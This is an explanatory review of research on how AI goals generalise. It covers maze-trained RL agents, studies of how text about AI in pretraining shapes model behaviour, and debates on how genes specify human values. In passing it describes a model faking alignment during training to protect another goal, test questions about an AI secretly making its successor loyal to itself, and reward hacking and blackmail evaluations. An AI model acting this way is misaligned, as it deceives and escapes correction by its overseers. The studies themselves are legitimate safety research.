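In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Jason Brown and Edward Young trained small neural networks to find an object in random 8-by-8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes. Agents earned 1 point for reaching it and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Some agents trained on one object for 3 million steps, and others went on to train on a second object for another 3 million. In some versions, the maze also contained a worthless object. In total, they trained 298 agents with different training histories.

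Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs, 100 times each, and some objects had a colour or shape that had never been a goal in training. The agents' choices were mostly consistent, even though training on one goal object at a time doesn't determine what an agent should do with such pairs. The researchers gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating. Scores based on three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 90% of the rest, excluding near-ties.

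Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, but one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and cared only a little about diamonds. Crosses were the most salient feature, meaning that agents came to value them most readily. Black was the least salient, probably because the maze walls were black too.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a color, as with red diamonds followed by red crosses, the second stage mostly strengthened the preference for that color. The agent then valued crosses much less than one trained only on red crosses.

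### Predicting goals from a training history

To predict these preferences, Brown and Young replaced each network of 4.8 million parameters with a list of just ten numbers, *w*, and simulated how training would change them. They call the method latent policy gradients. The value of an object to the agent is:

$$v(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

Here $\phi$ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each colour or shape it has and a 0 for each it lacks. *S* is a table that the researchers fitted to the agents' behaviour. It captures how readily agents come to value each feature, and how much training on one feature affects the value of another. If a maze contains objects A and B, the predicted chance of reaching A first is:

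$$P(A) = \frac{e^{v(A)}}{1 + e^{v(A)} + e^{v(B)}}$$

The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. Simulated training on a goal $\phi_g$ raises its value towards a ceiling, $1/\tau$, which reflects how well the agents generally learn. If a stage without worthless objects runs to completion, it changes *w* to:

$$w' = w + \frac{1/\tau - v(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^T\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^T\phi_g$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise. The rest of the formula divides that rise among the features, with more going to the salient ones. In the fitted model, crosses have a strength of 8.88 and red has 4.52, and each reduces the other's contribution by 0.41. For an agent trained on red crosses, shape accounts for 8.47/12.57, or 67%, of the goal's value and colour for 33%. For one trained on red diamonds, shape accounts for 44% and colour for 56%.

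The table applies the formula to two stages, starting from an agent with no preferences and setting the ceiling to 1:

| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.04 |
| Red diamond | 0.56 | −0.14 | 0.44 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.28 |

An agent that has trained on red diamonds already values red when it starts on red crosses. The goal's value therefore has less room to rise, and red takes a share of that rise too, so crosses end up with a value of 0.25 instead of 0.67. Diamonds keep nearly all their value because the second stage contains none. Psychologists found the same pattern in animals and called it blocking. An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light.

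The method correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 88% of pairs, or 79% when the researchers left out runs in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77% and 72% of pairs, respectively. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so order explains little of the overall variation. This may be partly because order had no strong effect when the two goals shared no feature, as in half the two-stage sequences without worthless objects.

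These agents are only a limited stand-in for large models. Their networks started out random and both stages of training included rewards, so the experiment shows that earlier rewarded goals persist, not that knowledge gained without reward shapes a goal. The preference for shape probably came from the type of network, since other researchers had already found that such networks tend to classify pictures by shape.

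Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and knew in advance which ten features could matter. Nobody has such a list for a language model, where the features that matter may be learned concepts such as honesty or passing a test. It seems reasonable to expect that training will strengthen whatever a large model can most easily use, but we can't learn what that will be from experiments with crosses and diamonds.

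### Does knowledge make a wrong goal more or less likely?

Pretraining gives a model many skills before reward begins to shape its goals. This can seem dangerous because a skilled model can pursue a wrong goal competently from the start, much as the CoinRun agents kept dodging obstacles while running past the coin. A model that recognizes it is in training might even pretend to have the intended goal to protect a different one. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) discusses this possibility.

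But prior knowledge might also make a wrong goal less likely. A model that already has a concept of honesty may need only a few rewarded examples to connect the reward with honesty, while a model without the concept would have to build it during training and might learn something simpler instead. Tice and colleagues suggest that starting close to the intended values could make a model less likely to acquire a wrong goal early and then protect it, but they leave testing this to future work.

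The maze results weakly support this idea. Agents usually did worse for a while when their goal changed, but some did not, because the new goal had a feature they already valued. Those agents had learned to value the feature from rewards, though, whereas a pretrained model may know what honesty is without valuing it.

The optimistic argument also depends on the intended concept being easier to use than its rivals. In the simplest form of the maze model, a feature of strength 9 alongside one of strength 1 gets 90% of the value. So it helps if pretraining raises the strength of "what the user wants" to 9, as long as the only rival is a crude habit. But a language model's pretraining data also includes a lot of text about tests, graders and rewards. If "what the grader checks" has a strength of 9 too, each concept gets half of the value, and rewards that fit both will not distinguish between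 them.

The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how harmful a wrong goal would be and the other is about how likely an agent is to acquire one. Knowledge could make crude mistakes rarer but the remaining ones more serious.

### Text about AI

Tice and colleagues tested whether text about AI in a model's training data affects its later behavior. They pretrained four small language models, with 6.9 billion parameters each, from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text from which they had removed most mentions of AI. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents, in which AIs faced tempting choices and behaved either well or badly.

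The researchers then asked 4,174 questions with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its own successor could make it follow the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. The table shows how often each model chose the bad option before any further training:

| Text about AI | Questions the invented documents drew on | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
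| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

At this stage a model only continues text, so its answers show how it expects an AI assistant to behave, which is not yet a goal. The researchers therefore trained all four models further on conversations and on pairs of better and worse replies. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model pretrained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about well-behaved AIs.

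The good examples worked almost as well when models got them only in the last 1% of training before the conversations. Those models chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models that got the examples throughout. A post about the same work, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, reports that harmless further training moved models back towards the rates they had shown before the conversations. But the good examples did not stop models from becoming broadly misaligned after training on a narrow set of harmful data.

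The questions were simple, and little in the later training pushed the models to change their answers. Its safety examples mostly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than AIs deceiving people or seeking power. It also included no reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which is now a large part of how companies train models.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) added that missing stage. It started with a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones. These two copies, and a third trained on neither, then went through reinforcement learning on maths, coding and other reasoning tasks, with no safety training.

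On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary conversation, the model trained on good documents did about as well as the one trained on bad ones. In tests where the models acted as agents, none was significantly better on average. Reinforcement learning affected the conversation results more than the documents did, and it improved behaviour on every conversation test except one that measured whether the model would resort to blackmail.

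Surprisingly, models trained on either set of documents did at least as well on every conversation test as models trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that even stories about AIs behaving badly may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour from fewer examples. Tice and colleagues found something similar. After further training, their model with extra bad examples behaved better than the one with ordinary text. This is the closest thing to evidence for the optimistic argument, because it suggests that having a concept may help even when the examples show bad behaviour. But OpenAI offers its explanation only as a hypothesis, and notes that the models might instead have become better at recognizing tests.

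AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that later training matters much more than pretraining. The group, which writes scenarios about advanced AI, points out that Claude behaves like the assistant it was trained to be, although the internet is full of stories about murderous machines. It also cites an Anthropic experiment in which fake documents describing Claude as a frequent reward hacker made the model cheat more, but even simple further training removed most of the effect.

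A reader of that essay replied that a model may fall back on characters from its pretraining when it meets a situation unlike its later training. This would fit the evidence quite well. The effects were largest in Tice and colleagues' experiment, where later training mostly left out the choices in the questions, just as the preference for diamonds survived a training stage without diamonds. But OpenAI's model had no safety training either, and the effects hardly carried over to its conversation and agent tests. So expectations from pretraining seem able to influence behaviour, but there is only weak evidence that they become lasting goals in capable models.

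### What genes can specify

People and animals face a version of the same problem, because their genes must influence what they want but are set before they learn anything. Alex Turner argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot directly attach fear to the idea of death. A child learns that idea, and the genome does not fix which neurons will represent it. An engineer would have the same difficulty if asked to write a program, before a neural network is trained, that finds the concept of a tree inside the trained network.

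Genes can use signals from the senses because the nerves from the eye are in predictable places, so a circuit could detect something like a cute face and release a reward. Turner concludes that inborn machinery is fairly simple and that most human values must form through learning. Part of the evidence comes from people born blind, whose brains develop very differently. Their concept of a person probably forms in a different place, yet they care about others as much as sighted people do.

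Readers raised several objections to Turner's argument. One was that the genome could identify a concept, such as trees, by encoding a few rough examples and later picking out whichever neurons responded most strongly to them. Turner accepts that this could work in principle but considers it unlikely, and at one point estimated a 3% chance that genes reach several interesting concepts this way.

Another objection is that animals had systems for regulating hunger and danger long before they had a cortex, the part of the brain that learns complex concepts. As the cortex learns to predict signals from the body, its concepts become connected to these older systems. For example, just thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can trigger bodily fear. Turner agrees that the essay should have discussed this, but doubts that anyone has shown that genes can influence abstract concepts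 in this way.

Steven Byrnes also thinks people learn their concepts from scratch, but puts more emphasis on inborn circuits. In Byrnes's account, a learning system builds a model of the world, while a steering system in the hypothalamus and brainstem provides rewards and other teaching signals. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that the desire to be liked must come from inborn circuits, partly because it appears early in children and across cultures. These circuits must somehow respond when an acquaintance's remark about politics implies that the listener is stupid, even though genes can't contain anything about the acquaintance or politics.

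Byrnes uses imprinting to show how this might work. A crude inborn detector responds to anything roughly like a mother. Between about 13 and 16 hours after the gosling hatches, each response trains a second detector to recognize whatever the gosling is seeing. Training then stops permanently. The second detector has learned what one particular goose looks like, but genes determine where its output goes, so an inborn circuit can use that output to reward the gosling for staying close. If the gosling saw a boot instead of a goose during those hours, the same circuit rewards it for following the boot.

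Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch, not an established explanation, and it leaves much of Turner's argument intact. When readers brought up imprinting, Turner replied that it begins with something the animal can see, so the genome never has to locate an abstract concept. Still, the sketch shows how a simple inborn signal can give an animal a learned goal that the genome could not have specified.

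The two positions are closer than they appear. One commenter on *The heritability of human values*, a critique of Turner's view, estimates that our inborn reward circuits would take thousands of lines of code to describe, while everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Even thousands of lines would be far more elaborate than a reward of 1 for reaching a red cross.

### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

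Salience seems to have a counterpart in animals. A reader of Turner's essay describes research suggesting that people have no innate fear of snakes and spiders, but pay extra attention to their shapes and so learn to fear them more easily. Similarly, the networks in the mazes had no preference for crosses at first but readily acquired one. Blocking also occurs in both animals and networks, although they need not learn in the same way.

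Other features of animal wanting have no close counterpart in the training methods described so far. For example, a rat's bodily state changes the value of food or salt, sometimes only after incentive learning. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that appears to respond to undernourishment by producing hunger, making food more rewarding, and reducing growth and sensitivity to pain. The maze agents, by contrast, received 1 point for each red cross, however many they had already reached.

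An animal's brain also seems to use many teaching signals. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specific cost functions, each training a different part of the cortex. The policy-gradient methods, by contrast, use the same return to adjust the whole network. They have no equivalent of a gosling's detector for its mother, which learns from its own signal for a few hours and then stays fixed while the rest of the brain keeps learning.

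Social feelings may depend on a further mechanism. Byrnes suggests that seeing someone get punched in the stomach briefly activates a weak version of the observer's own reaction to being punched. Inborn circuits could turn this signal into sympathy or, if the victim is a rival, pleasure. A language model can predict how a person would feel, but its designers gave it no inborn reactions that such a prediction could trigger.

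Language models also differ from the rats in the empty maze, which were already hungry while they learned its layout. A language model learns a great deal about what people want before reward training gives it anything to pursue. It can read a description of the intended goal in advance, which no rat could do, so we can't learn from the animal experiments whether such a description makes the goal easier to adopt.
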